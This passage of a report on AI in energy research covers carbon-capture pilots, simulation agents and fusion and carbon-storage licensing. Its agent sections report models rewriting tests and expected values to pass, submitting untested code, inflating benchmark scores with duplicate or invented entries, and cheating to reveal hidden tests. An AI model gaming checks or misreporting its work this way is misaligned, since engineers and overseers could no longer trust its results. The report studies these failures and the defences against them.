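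Orbital Materials came closest to a working capture plant. In December 2024 the company and Amazon's cloud-computing division announced a partnership to develop carbon removal for data centres (Amazon, 2024). The plan was to use a data centre's waste heat to regenerate an AI-designed sorbent, and Orbital Materials' *The Future of Data Center Technology* gave the end of 2025 as the expected date of a first test. The site was to be a British data centre owned by the cloud company Civo. A company statement in National Law Review's *Orbital Materials Partners with Civo to Pilot Data Center-Integrated Carbon Removal Technology* says that AI had already improved the sorbent's performance tenfold. Semafor also reported the plan before there were any results.

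A tenfold improvement means little unless readers know what improved and from what starting value. COF-609 takes up about 1,360 times as much carbon dioxide as the same framework without its amines. But at the concentration found in air, it holds only 13 milligrams per gram of sorbent, less than a sixth of COF-999's capacity.

No measured results from the Civo trial appear to be public, although the end of 2025 has passed. Tech.eu's *Orbital Industries secures $50M to scale data centre infrastructure systems* (2026) describes a company, also co-founded by Jonathan Godwin, that now sells cooling systems for data centres. The article does not mention carbon capture. The trial may have failed, started late or produced results that the company has not published.

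CuspAI, a British start-up, also began with air capture. It helped create the Open DAC dataset and has since moved into other materials, according to Fortune (2025). Chemical Engineering reports that CuspAI searched about 300 trillion possible structures in six months for the water-treatment company Kemira and delivered more than 5,000 MOF designs. The designs, which came from a discovery phase, are meant to remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, from water. No measured carbon dioxide uptake for a CuspAI material appears to be public either.

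Companies that already make MOFs may provide more measurements. One of them, Numat, announced a collaboration with Meta in which its experimental findings could help researchers check and improve their predictions. The findings would be most useful if they included Numat's failures.

Some other air-capture technologies have been tested with outside oversight. NETL, a US government energy laboratory, oversaw a field test at the National Carbon Capture Center in Alabama. Climeworks, a Swiss company, says that upgrades, including a better sorbent, more than doubled the capture performance of its Mammoth plant in Iceland, according to ESG Today's *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant*. This is again a ratio reported by the operator, but it comes from a working plant.

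If Orbital's trial did start late, that would not be unusual. Frontier, which buys carbon removal in advance for large companies, reports that many of its suppliers expected delays or fell short of their contracts in 2025.

### Planned and achieved capture at working plants

Capture plants designed without AI have often missed their targets too, mostly for reasons largely unrelated to how much carbon dioxide a sorbent can hold.

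At Boundary Dam, a coal-fired power station in Saskatchewan, a liquid amine captures carbon dioxide from one generating unit. According to The Boilermaker Reporter's *SaskPower to capture 90% of Unit 3 CO2 at Boundary Dam plant*, the owner, SaskPower, planned to capture 90 per cent of the unit's carbon dioxide, roughly a million tonnes a year. SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2026) gives the total captured from the start in 2014 to the end of 2025 as 7.33 million tonnes. Including the first half of 2026, the average is about 650,000 tonnes a year.

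The plant captures much more when it runs without interruption. In the first quarter of 2026 it ran almost continuously and captured an average of 2,598 tonnes a day, SaskPower reports. At that rate it would capture about 950,000 tonnes a year. But in the second quarter of 2025 it was available only 12 per cent of the time because of a major overhaul, in which SaskPower replaced packing, the material that spreads the liquid inside the absorber towers. A year later, SaskPower shut the plant again for planned maintenance that included chemical cleaning and more work on the packing. In May 2018 the plant captured 28.7 per cent of its maximum. DiscoverEstevan (2018) attributes this to scheduled maintenance, a fault in a compressor cooler and two unplanned outages at the power station.

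Boundary Dam removes sulphur dioxide in a separate tower before the carbon dioxide absorber and makes acid from it. A sorbent that tolerated sulphur dioxide could remove the need for that equipment, but a screening study that simulates only carbon dioxide would not show this advantage.

Gorgon, a natural-gas project that Chevron operates in Western Australia, has fallen much further short. The plant separates carbon dioxide from the gas and is supposed to store it in sandstone about 2 kilometres below Barrow Island. The project's approval required Chevron to use all practicable means to inject at least 80 per cent of this carbon dioxide. In the year to June 2022, Chevron injected 1.65 of 5 million tonnes, or a third, according to PE Media Network's *Gorgon injected a third of carbon dioxide last year*. In 2024–25 it injected 1.33 of 5.22 million tonnes, or 25 per cent, according to IEEFA,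 a research institute that is critical of carbon storage. RenewEconomy's *Expensive failure* reports that Gorgon has never reached 80 per cent.

The shortfalls at Gorgon came from limits on injecting the carbon dioxide, not from separating it, so a better capture material would not have increased the amount stored. The sandstone is full of water, so injecting gas raises the pressure, and Chevron has to pump water out to make room. In slides from 2022, Chevron rates the injection wells as better than expected. However, the pressure management system started late and performed below expectations, with large amounts of solids and some leftover hydrocarbons in the water. Chevron had to hold back injection to limit the pressure. A regulatory limit on injection rates, in force until late 2021, also contributed to the first shortfall. Chevron Australia says it is now expanding the water system so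 that it can inject more.

A membrane pilot in Grimsby, England, has a better reported record. Its membranes are thin films that let carbon dioxide through more easily than other gases. CemNet reports that the operator, Cool Planet Technologies, demonstrated capture rates within 1 per cent of its predictions, with probes measuring the carbon dioxide before and after capture. Membranes may be easier to predict at larger scale because a bigger plant can use more modules of the same kind.

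The account comes from the operator and includes neither a dataset nor the length of the run. A live demonstration can confirm the capture rate on the day but is too short to show slow ageing. CemNet adds that the two modules at Grimsby can capture up to 37,000 tonnes a year. That is unlikely to be the amount captured during the demonstrations, because it is far more than the 10,000 tonnes planned for the company's next plant, at a cement works in Höver, Germany. That plant was due to start in the second quarter of 2026, and its first year would test the membranes for much longer and in the exhaust of a working cement kiln.

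## AI agents that run the simulations and judge the results

In most of the projects described so far, people chose the checks and read the results. An agent can now do all of this, from proposing the design to writing the final report. This saves a lot of work, but a single misunderstanding can then affect both the design and its check.

Suppose an agent designs a water-cooled tungsten tile that must carry 10 megawatts per square metre and stay below 1,200 degrees Celsius. It makes the tile 1 centimetre thick and tells the simulation to hold the back face at the water's temperature, 150 degrees. Hot tungsten conducts about 100 watts per metre per degree, so the temperature rises across the tile by

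10,000,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1,000 degrees,

and the front face reaches 1,150. The agent compares the simulation with this textbook formula, finds that they agree and reports success. But water cannot draw off that much heat unless the metal is hotter than the water. If each degree of difference removes 50,000 watts per square metre, the back face settles 200 degrees above the water and the front face reaches 1,350. The agent's check failed to reveal this because it used the same wrong boundary condition as the simulation.

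### Errors that survive a successful run

A silent error is a wrong answer from a run that finishes normally. An agent can cause one by copying settings from an example that only sounds similar. *PhyNiKCE* (2026) describes a search for "homogeneous isotropic turbulence" (turbulence that is statistically the same everywhere and in every direction) that returns the settings for a cyclone. These settings are valid input for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid-flow code, but they describe a different kind of flow.

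OpenFOAM can catch some unit errors because it tracks the dimensions of each quantity and stops if someone adds a pressure to a length. *SwarmFoam* (2026) lists mismatched dimensions among the errors its agents made. A wrong unit with the right dimension is harder to catch. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built three factory models with the wrong time unit, and all three ran and passed the automatic checks. If an agent entered a capture plant's 48-minute cycle as 48 seconds, the simulated plant would complete 60 times as many cycles a day, and every mass balance would still hold.

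Agents also choose equations that do not fit the problem. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) reports that a GPT model used the Boussinesq approximation, which assumes that density varies only slightly, for a flow with a temperature difference of 970 degrees. A gas heated from 300 to 1,270 kelvin at constant pressure would lose about three-quarters of its density.

An unconverged solution can look finished. Many solvers start from a guess and improve it step by step. If each step removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error, and an agent stops when the answer changes by 0.1 per cent between steps, the answer is still off by about 10 per cent, because that last change was only a hundredth of the error.

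Agents can also loosen the requirement they are supposed to meet. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents 17 finite-element tasks, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how it deforms. The agents could test and revise their own code. The researchers examined 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation.

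In 30 of them (12 per cent), the agent had changed a test, or its reading of the result, instead of correcting the code. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its own wrong output. In 11 cases, the tests were too lenient to detect meaningful errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a structure that did not move would have passed.

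In 71 cases (28.5 per cent), the code and the test shared an unchecked assumption or error, as with the tile. The most common weaknesses were testing too few shapes or loads (73 per cent) and relying on general properties such as symmetry (70 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. These shares are approximate because language models assigned the categories, and the three initial judges fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases.

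### Success rates under independent checking

Several recent evaluations compare an agent's results with answers it cannot see. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tests general-purpose coding agents on six sets of simulation tasks. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) includes 14 fluid-dynamics tasks that agents carry out on a computer desktop. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), from the company Mercor, has 26 long engineering tasks, including the design of an electric aircraft and concrete buildings. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 26 research problems, three of them in plasma physics.

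| Evaluation | Condition for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hamdi and colleagues: finite elements, one attempt without running the code | Output matches a reference program | 87.1% |
| Shi and Zhang: 110 OpenFOAM cases | Flow fields match a reference solution | 96.4% |
| Shi and Zhang: 15 physics and engineering problems | The benchmark's own criterion | 33.3% |
| *OSWorld-Science*: 14 OpenFOAM tasks | Converged solutions on a coarse and a fine grid | 14 of 14; all models together, 77 of 168 runs |
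| Cole and colleagues: 26 engineering tasks | Score on hidden cases, from 0 (starting design) to 100 (estimated ceiling) | 54.6 |
| Geng and colleagues: 26 research problems | Explanation breaks no basic scientific constraint | 16 of 26 |

AI agents have improved quickly on standard fluid-flow cases. In *CFDLLMBench* (2025), the best agent had an execution score of 0.836 out of 1 on the basic OpenFOAM cases, but it succeeded on only 34 per cent because its results were physically inaccurate. A year later, Shi and Zhang's best agent reached 96.4 per cent after reading a relevant tutorial and 80.9 per cent without tutorials, though the success criteria may differ in detail. Because it depended on a tutorial, the higher figure is a better guide to routine simulations than to unusual designs.

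A high score also means little unless readers know what counted as success. The same agent scored 100 per cent on four other benchmarks, but those count a case as solved once it runs to convergence, so the mistaken tile simulation would have passed.

Consistency is another problem. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its finite-element code, it had an estimated 96.5 per cent chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1 per cent chance of getting all three right. The higher figure is useful to an engineer only if another check can identify the correct program.

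The plasma problems in EurekaBench use established simulation codes. In one, agents must explain why different turbulence models predict different fusion power for the same reactor. Geng and colleagues do not give separate plasma scores in their main results. Across all 26 problems, GPT-6 Astra predicted measurements almost as well as the human reference (47.4 against 48.8 per cent), but its explanations supported only 29.4 per cent of the insights the experts sought, compared with 69.7 per cent for the human reference. The comparison of insights somewhat favours people, because the experts drew many of them from the human studies.

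In process engineering, which covers the design of whole capture plants, the evidence is mainly demonstrations. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) describes an agent that adjusted a simulated plant to produce purer methanol. The researchers leave the final decisions to human engineers because language models fail unpredictably.

### Material Discovery Bench

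Agents have also searched for new materials from start to finish. In August 2026, Discovered Materials, which has its own laboratory, reported results for seven frontier models on its *Material Discovery Bench*. It asked the models for new dielectrics (electrical insulators) that conduct heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. These are not energy materials, but the task resembles the search for sorbents.

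A candidate had to have a thermal conductivity of at least 20 watts per metre per degree, have a dielectric constant below 10 and meet two stiffness minimums. It also had to be dynamically stable, meaning that small vibrations of its atoms do not grow until the crystal changes shape. The organisers recomputed the properties with DFT. All seven models found materials that passed, more than 500 in total. The average per run ranged from 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 4.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

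The models also had to propose recipes for making thin films of their materials. Reviewers thought only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a reasonable chance of working. They would not attempt 81 per cent of that model's recipes, 96 per cent of Claude Opus 5's or any of Kimi K3's. Most of the rejected recipes gave no reasonable way to form the intended crystal.

A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by thin-film specialists, who also reviewed its grading. A chemist might still find another way to make a material whose recipe was bad. Dynamic stability does not prove that a material can be made, because the same atoms may be more stable as a different compound. Discovered Materials was still trying to make the one promising candidate when it published these results, so no materials had been confirmed in the laboratory.

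### Raising a score without improving the design

During an earlier run of that benchmark, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. It described the crystal with larger and larger repeating blocks, just as a chessboard can be described by a repeating block of four squares or sixteen. The novelty check compared the blocks and treated each as a new material. Reducing every crystal to its smallest repeating block before the comparison would have caught this. In another run, the model submitted an invented thermal conductivity 15 times in a row, although it had been told to use measured values and that the grader would recompute them.

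*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping causes of this behaviour, which is known as reward hacking. The score may reward the wrong thing, as a stellarator score would if it had no term for coil complexity. Or the designers may have left a constraint implicit, as they would if they allowed the agent to coarsen the grid on which the program measures the field.

The clearest evidence that a capable model will look for such openings comes from software tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

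The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Cheating seems to be much rarer in other settings. Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3 per cent), and none of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score. Even a low rate could matter in a long design search, though. If 1.3 per cent of runs successfully exploited a flaw, there would be a 73 per cent chance of at least one such run in 100. An engineer who kept only the highest-scoring run would then probably choose one that cheated, for the same reason that a search favours designs that a surrogate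 overrates.

### Separating the checker from the designer

One defence is to give the agent no control over the acceptance test. Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, let GPT-5.6 Sol choose which stellarator shape to improve next, how detailed its boundary should be and how much weight to give each goal. A fixed program then ran the equilibrium code DESC, calculated the results and applied limits the agent could not change. Of the 23 starting shapes, 5 met every limit before the search and 19 did afterwards.

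The limits still shaped the result, as the median of the sharpest curvature fell from 62.56 to 33.00 per metre, just inside the limit of 33.2. These designs would therefore also need a safety margin. Because DESC was used for both the optimisation and the final measurement, a fault in it could affect both.

The agent in another stellarator project, *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (2026), had more freedom. Its search varied the target aspect ratio, the convergence tolerances and the points at which the program evaluated the design. Researchers need to measure any apparent improvement from such a search again with the original settings.

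A second agent can write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, so that one wrote the program and the other tested it. The tester received the specification and a compiled program, but not the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could approve the final submission.

In one case, the coder's first program matched an exact solution almost perfectly. The tester then shifted the whole boundary of the simulated material sideways. Every interior point should have moved the same distance as the boundary, but one did not, and the coder traced the error to a wrong derivative. With Astra as coder, the estimated chance of getting three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8 per cent, the highest in the study. The researchers did not run either model alone with the same tools, so it is unclear how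 much of the gain came from separating the coder and tester. The testers also approved 16 wrong programs in 170 runs.

A second checker helps less if it makes the same errors as the designer. Suppose 20 designs in 100 are wrong and a checker catches 90 per cent of errors. If its mistakes are independent of the designer's, 2 wrong designs get through. If it shares the error behind 6 of the 20, it misses those 6 and about 1.4 of the other 14, so about 7 get through. Using a different language model as the checker may reduce this overlap, but both models may have learned the same error from the same textbooks or examples.

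*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that adding an AI judge reduced the silent-error rate from 42 per cent to 1.5 per cent in 134 cases. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), an AI reviewer rejected the same 10 of 25 simulations that fixed tests had rejected. The reviewer helped diagnose the faults, such as placeholder values used in place of copper's properties, but these results don't show that it can find errors the tests miss.

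The number of defects a checker catches also depends on what it compares the model with. The factory researchers planted 45 defects in correct models. Eight general checks, such as whether items were conserved, caught 11, while comparison with a reference model caught 32. A truly new energy design has no reference model, so its checkers must rely more on general properties and simplified cases with known answers.

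### Second codes and withheld cases

Coding agents make it easier to obtain a second simulation code for checking a design. In *gyaradax*, Galletti, Volkmann and Brandstetter (2026) used them to translate the gyrokinetic code GKW from the older language Fortran into one suited to graphics processors. They compared the new code's results with cases that have exact solutions and with GKW's own results. These comparisons test the translation well, but the new code may contain the same errors as GKW. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence for a plasma design than agreement between GKW and a code that another group wrote from the equations.

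The inputs to the two codes also have to be independent. If the agent that designed the tile wrote both, it would probably use the wrong boundary condition in both. An engineer should write the second input from the design drawings and requirements, without looking at the first.

Test cases hidden from an agent show whether its design works outside the conditions the agent used to develop it. Cole and colleagues scored agents' finished work on both the examples the agents could see and hidden cases, and the hidden scores were 18 points lower on average. In one task, agents wrote programs to reconstruct machine parts from drawings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on similar hidden parts.

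When Cole and colleagues asked the agents to forecast their scores on the hidden cases, the agents overestimated by 21 points on average. Their forecast ranges were meant to contain 80 per cent of the scores but contained only 55 per cent. Asking agents to validate each change before accepting it did not improve the final scores on two tasks, probably because they checked against the same examples as before. The attempt that did best on those examples still usually did better than a random one on the hidden cases, so the examples were useful for choosing between attempts.

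For a capture plant, the withheld cases could include humid gas, a cold start or a failed fan. These cases are a useful test only if the agent has no access to them. In preliminary runs, some of Hamdi's agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated the agents. Reporting a hidden result back to the agent also reveals something about the test, so engineers need fresh cases for the final decision.

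### Logs and expert review

Zhang and colleagues logged the settings and outcome of all 734 optimisation steps their agent attempted, including the failures. Such a record shows how many designs the agent tried before it found the one it reported. The log must also identify the exact version tested, because in 15 of Hamdi's failed cases the agent changed its program after the last test and submitted the untested version.

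*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) suggests that software should not let an agent that draws machine parts declare a part finished until it has shown the agent measurements of the final shape. In the study, silent failures depended mainly on whether the agent could declare a part finished without seeing those measurements. The study used common parts, and failures may be more frequent with new shapes. A log can confirm that an agent took the measurements, but not that they were the right ones.

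Experts can judge whether an agent's research is sound, but they need time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, but the reviewers found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence and that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled.

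The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. It is still useful evidence about checking, because AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections and the agents mostly added caveats and continued with the same weak designs. A check on an energy design therefore needs someone with the authority to stop the project when the design fails.

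### The Genesis Mission

The US government plans to use agents in energy research on a large scale. A November 2025 executive order launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to connect supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The order calls for agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate research. Its priority fields include nuclear fission and fusion.

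The order contains rules on security and data access and requires annual progress reports, but it does not specify how to verify or validate a design that an agent proposes. The department's laboratories would be well placed to do this because they maintain many of the simulation codes and have experimental data that they could withhold from the agents. For example, physicists could set aside some shots from the DIII-D tokamak, ask an agent to predict them, and compare its predictions with the measurements.

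## How fusion machines and carbon-storage sites are approved

A public authority can stop a fusion machine or a carbon-storage site even if its designers, or their agents, are satisfied with it. In the United States, the operator needs a licence for the radioactive material in a fusion machine and a permit for any well that injects carbon dioxide for long-term storage. Both applications depend heavily on calculations, because the authority has to decide before the machine runs or the gas goes underground. Storage operators must then keep comparing their model with measurements. Some of the most important calculations for a fusion machine are hard to test even after the machine starts.

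### Why US fusion machines are not licensed as reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asserted authority over commercial fusion devices in 2009, but put off writing rules until the technology was closer to market. In January 2023, its staff gave the agency's five commissioners three options. The commissioners could regulate fusion machines like fission reactors, or under the rules for by-product material, a legal category that covers tritium and material made radioactive in accelerators. They could also combine the two approaches, using criteria to decide which machines were hazardous enough for the reactor rules.

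The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff recommended the hybrid approach, but in April 2023 the commissioners voted unanimously for the by-product rules, according to Mondaq's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Unanimously Votes To Separate Fusion Energy Regulation* (2023). A law firm that had campaigned for this outcome wrote the article. In 2024 Congress passed a law classifying material made radioactive by a fusion machine as by-product material.

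The proposed rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), justifies the choice on physical grounds. A fission reactor needs active control to stop its chain reaction, then emergency cooling because its fuel stays hot. A fusion reaction stops when control fails, and the machine contains no fissile material. Neutrons make the surrounding structure radioactive, so it keeps producing some heat, but the NRC does not expect this to require emergency cooling. The NRC also expects credible accidents to expose a person outside the site to less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly three years of natural background radiation.

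The NRC wrote the rule for "near-term" machines, which it defines by these expected characteristics rather than by date. The term covers all the main approaches that companies now pursue, including tokamaks and stellarators, so a stellarator with an AI-proposed shape would still qualify. The shape affects the plasma's performance much more than the hazard, which depends mainly on how much tritium the machine holds and which materials its neutrons strike.

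### Who grants the licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its proposed rule for fusion machines on 26 February 2026 and took comments until 27 May, according to its *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status* (2026). An earlier schedule, reported in NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power*, set the final rule for October 2026. The NRC was still working on it in August, and CATF, an environmental group, does not expect it until 2027. The legal deadline is the end of 2027.

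Developers can apply before the NRC's fusion rule is final, because the by-product rules already exist and most states administer them. The NRC has given this authority to 40 "Agreement States", which are responsible for about 90 per cent of licensed nuclear materials, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). In February, 38 of the 39 Agreement States at the time had authority over the category that includes fusion-made material (Mondaq, 2026). SPARC is in Massachusetts, an Agreement State, so the state licenses it. On 9 June 2026, Tennessee brought in the first state rule written specifically for fusion. Once the NRC's rule is final, the states will have three years to adopt the parts that must be uniform.

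State regulators may have to judge a dose calculation for a kind of machine they have never seen. According to slides from CRCPD, the association of state radiation officials, no guidance had been published for performing or reviewing such calculations, and states had handled them case by case with outside help. The NRC's guidance on these calculations is still a draft.

### What an applicant has to show

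Under the proposed rule, an application includes a general description of the machine, a summary of operating and emergency procedures, and an account of who is responsible for radiation safety. It also covers how the applicant will train staff, inspect and maintain the equipment, and keep track of radioactive material. Applicants with an unusual machine can take an alternative route by explaining how it differs and why it is still safe. Nothing on the list concerns how the designers arrived at the design, so an AI-proposed machine follows the same procedure as any other. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026) notes that the framework makes developers more responsible for establishing and supporting their own safety case.

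| Subject | What the applicant calculates | What can be measured later |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Doses to workers and the public | Thickness and density of the walls; radiation levels around the running machine |
| Tritium | The amount in the whole plant | Tritium in storage, in the air and in the exhaust; much less easily, tritium inside components |
| Activated material | Which radioactive substances the neutrons create, and how much of each | Radiation from components and waste |
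| Accidents | The highest dose to a person off site | Some of the inputs, but not the accident itself |

Shielding has the best checks. In its draft guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a standard calculation method for particle accelerators, or an equivalent that also handles high-energy neutrons. The applicant must submit the calculations and their assumptions, then inspect the shielding during construction, including the thickness and density of the concrete and the gaps where cables pass through.

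A small construction fault can matter because shielding works exponentially. Suppose 40 centimetres of concrete cuts the dose tenfold. A wall 2 metres thick then reduces it by a factor of 100,000. If the concrete is 5 per cent less dense than specified, the wall performs like one 1.9 metres thick, and the dose behind it rises by a factor of

10^(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 1.8.

A shielding calculation done without error could still be wrong about the actual wall. A radiation meter would show the discrepancy soon after the machine started.

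Activated material is harder to predict because it depends on the exact composition of the structure. The NRC says it does not yet know which radioactive substances will matter most, since developers have not chosen or developed many of the materials. Small impurities can determine how the waste must be disposed of. A search program that scored candidate alloys only on strength and heat resistance would not account for this effect on disposal. Under the proposed rule, unfamiliar fusion waste would have to go to a disposal site whose operator has calculated that someone who accidentally dug into it would receive no more than 0.5 rem a year. Nobody can test this calculation directly either.

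The accident calculation decides whether the applicant needs an emergency plan for the public. Above certain quantities of loose radioactive material, an applicant must either submit such a plan or show that the dose off site would not exceed 1 rem. The NRC's reactor-safety advisers have estimated that a tritium release must stay below about 50 grams to avoid an evacuation. If 50 grams corresponds to 1 rem, an applicant with 800 grams who calculates that 5 per cent would escape gets

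800 × 0.05 / 50 = 0.8 rem,

and needs no plan for the public. If 10 per cent would really escape, the dose is 1.6 rem. The outcome depends on the predicted fraction, which comes from a simulation of broken pipes, hot surfaces and air rushing into the vacuum vessel. Experiments can test parts of that simulation, but nobody will stage the full accident at a finished plant.

### Tritium that nobody can locate

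The lithium blanket around the plasma produces tritium, the plasma burns it, and metal absorbs it, so an operator cannot simply weigh it. Companies have told the NRC that their plants would hold about 5 to 10 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of tritium. At roughly 10,000 curies per gram, that is about 500 to 1,000 grams.

Existing rules require operators to report lost tritium within 30 days of discovering the loss if more than 10 millicuries, or a millionth of a gram, is still missing. If an operator with 500 grams could measure its stock to within 0.1 per cent, the uncertainty would be half a gram, or 500,000 times the reporting threshold. One Agreement State has already raised the threshold for a licensee that could not account for such small amounts, and the NRC has asked for comments on whether to raise it nationally.

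The draft guidance therefore allows operators to calculate their inventory by adding up the tritium they bought and bred, then subtracting what they burned, lost or shipped away. This may work well for small research machines. But a power plant burns about 56 kilograms a year for each gigawatt of heat, according to the same advisers, and has to breed the same amount. If the calculated production were wrong by 1 per cent, the calculated inventory would be off by 560 grams after a year, which is as much as some plants would hold in total.

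Under the guidance, these accounts should help detect leaks, theft and diversion. Tritium is used in nuclear weapons, so a large unexplained balance is a security problem as well as a safety one. The operator would have to reduce the uncertainty by measuring the tritium in storage often and checking the calculated breeding rate against what the blanket delivers.

### A safe machine may still produce no net power

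A by-product licence covers the possession, use and production of radioactive material. The NRC says its draft guidance is not meant to address the technical development or commercial side of fusion machines. A machine could therefore stay licensed for its whole life without ever delivering more electricity than it consumes.

Poor plasma performance makes some of the safety case easier, because fewer fusion reactions produce fewer neutrons. ARC's shielding must be designed for the highest of the plant's predicted fusion powers, about 1,300 megawatts. Shielding designed for the lowest, about 900 megawatts, would face 44 per cent more neutrons than expected if the plant reached 1,300. A surrogate model that overestimates fusion power would mislead investors but leave extra margin in the shielding.

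Although nobody has to prove that a fusion plant will make money, the safety reviewer does need to know how uncertain the plasma prediction is, because it affects how much tritium the plant will hold. A plasma burns only a small share of the fuel that passes through it, and the plant recovers the rest. At 1 gigawatt, the plasma burns 56 kilograms of tritium a year, or about 6.4 grams an hour. If it burns 2 per cent of its tritium on each pass, the plant must circulate 320 grams an hour. If the plant is designed for 2 per cent but the plasma burns only 1 per cent, it must circulate 640 grams an hour. A plant that took an hour to recover and recycle the fuel would then hold 320 grams more tritium than planned, and more could escape in an accident.

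### Lighter rules or stricter review

Supporters of the by-product rules argue that reactor rules address dangers that fusion doesn't pose. In a white paper written before the vote, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff argued that fusion's radiological hazards are much lower than those of today's large fission plants because fusion involves no chain reaction or nuclear fuel such as uranium or plutonium. The Fusion Industry Association warned of overregulation. *The Fusion Framework*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear energy, calls the by-product framework the most sensible near-term solution, and a foundation rather than a final answer.

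A second argument is that if licensing delayed the early machines, it would also delay the measurements needed to judge later ones. This argument is strongest for machines such as SPARC, which are small enough that a wrong prediction endangers the equipment more than the neighbours.

The case for stricter review comes from inside the NRC. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), a letter from the agency's independent reactor-safety experts, objected to the staff's white paper. The experts agreed that present experiments pose very small hazards, but called it incorrect to state categorically that power plants would have much lower radiological hazards than existing reactors. They gave several reasons:

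- A power plant would have about a kilogram of tritium in active use, at high temperatures where it passes through metal much more easily.
- After shutdown, parts that face the plasma could give off up to 1 megawatt of heat per cubic metre, about as much as a conventional reactor core.
- The magnets would store 10 to 100 gigajoules, equivalent to roughly 2 to 24 tonnes of TNT, and an electric arc could melt nearby barriers that hold radioactive material in.

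The experts recommended the hybrid. They would have allowed by-product licences for machines with less than about 10 grams of tritium in active use and neutron damage that displaced at most one atom in ten. Releasing all 10 grams would still be well below the 50 grams that could require an evacuation. Larger plants would have come under a stricter framework, which the NRC could develop while it learned from the small ones. Without this split, they feared, the by-product rules might not demand enough rigour from designers, and the NRC would keep adding requirements until the rules became a patchwork resembling those for reactors.

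The two sides largely agree about small machines but disagree about commercial plants, for which companies expect inventories 50 to 100 times the experts' limit. The NRC kept no such limit. It relies on its power to add licence conditions case by case, and its staff must alert the commissioners if a design presents hazards well beyond those of near-term machines. This gives developers flexibility, but reviewers must recognise unusual hazards in applications that the developers wrote.

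The evidence does not settle the dispute over heat. The experts point out that the heat per cubic metre does not show whether a part would melt, because that also depends on the part's size and surroundings. But the NRC's expectation that no emergency cooling is needed is a prediction, since no fusion power plant has yet run and shut down. A reviewer should ask for the calculation behind that prediction whenever a design changes the blanket or the materials near the plasma.

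### Britain's choice

Britain made a similar decision in the Energy Act 2023, which exempts fusion energy facilities from the nuclear site licence that fission power stations need from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Instead, the Health and Safety Executive oversees the safety of workers and the public, as it does at chemical plants, and in England the Environment Agency issues permits for radioactive waste and discharges. Both bodies oversaw JET, so they have experience with a machine that used tritium.

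British safety law generally requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so an operator that meets a fixed dose limit must still take any further precaution that is worth its cost. To judge this, the operator needs estimates, again from models, of how likely an accident is and how much the precaution would help. The British exemption, like the US rule, sets no tritium limit above which a fusion plant needs a reactor licence. Neither country's approval process requires proof that the plant will produce net power.

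### The plume model in a Class VI permit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or in some states the state government, issues permits for carbon-storage wells. These are called Class VI permits, after the EPA's category for wells that store carbon dioxide long term. They are mainly meant to protect underground sources of drinking water. Injected carbon dioxide, or the salty water it pushes aside, could reach these sources through a fault, a weak spot in the overlying rock or an old well.

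The operator must first predict where injection could endanger drinking water. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Area of review and corrective action* requires a computer model based on detailed geological data and the planned injection rates and pressures. The model must account for variations in the rock, poor data, and possible leaks through faults and wells. It must simulate the movement of the gas and displaced water until the plume stops moving or the pressure is too low to push fluid into drinking water, or for a fixed period set by the regulator. Within the resulting area of review, the operator must find every well and mine that may pierce the sealing rock, check how the abandoned wells were plugged, and repair those that could leak.

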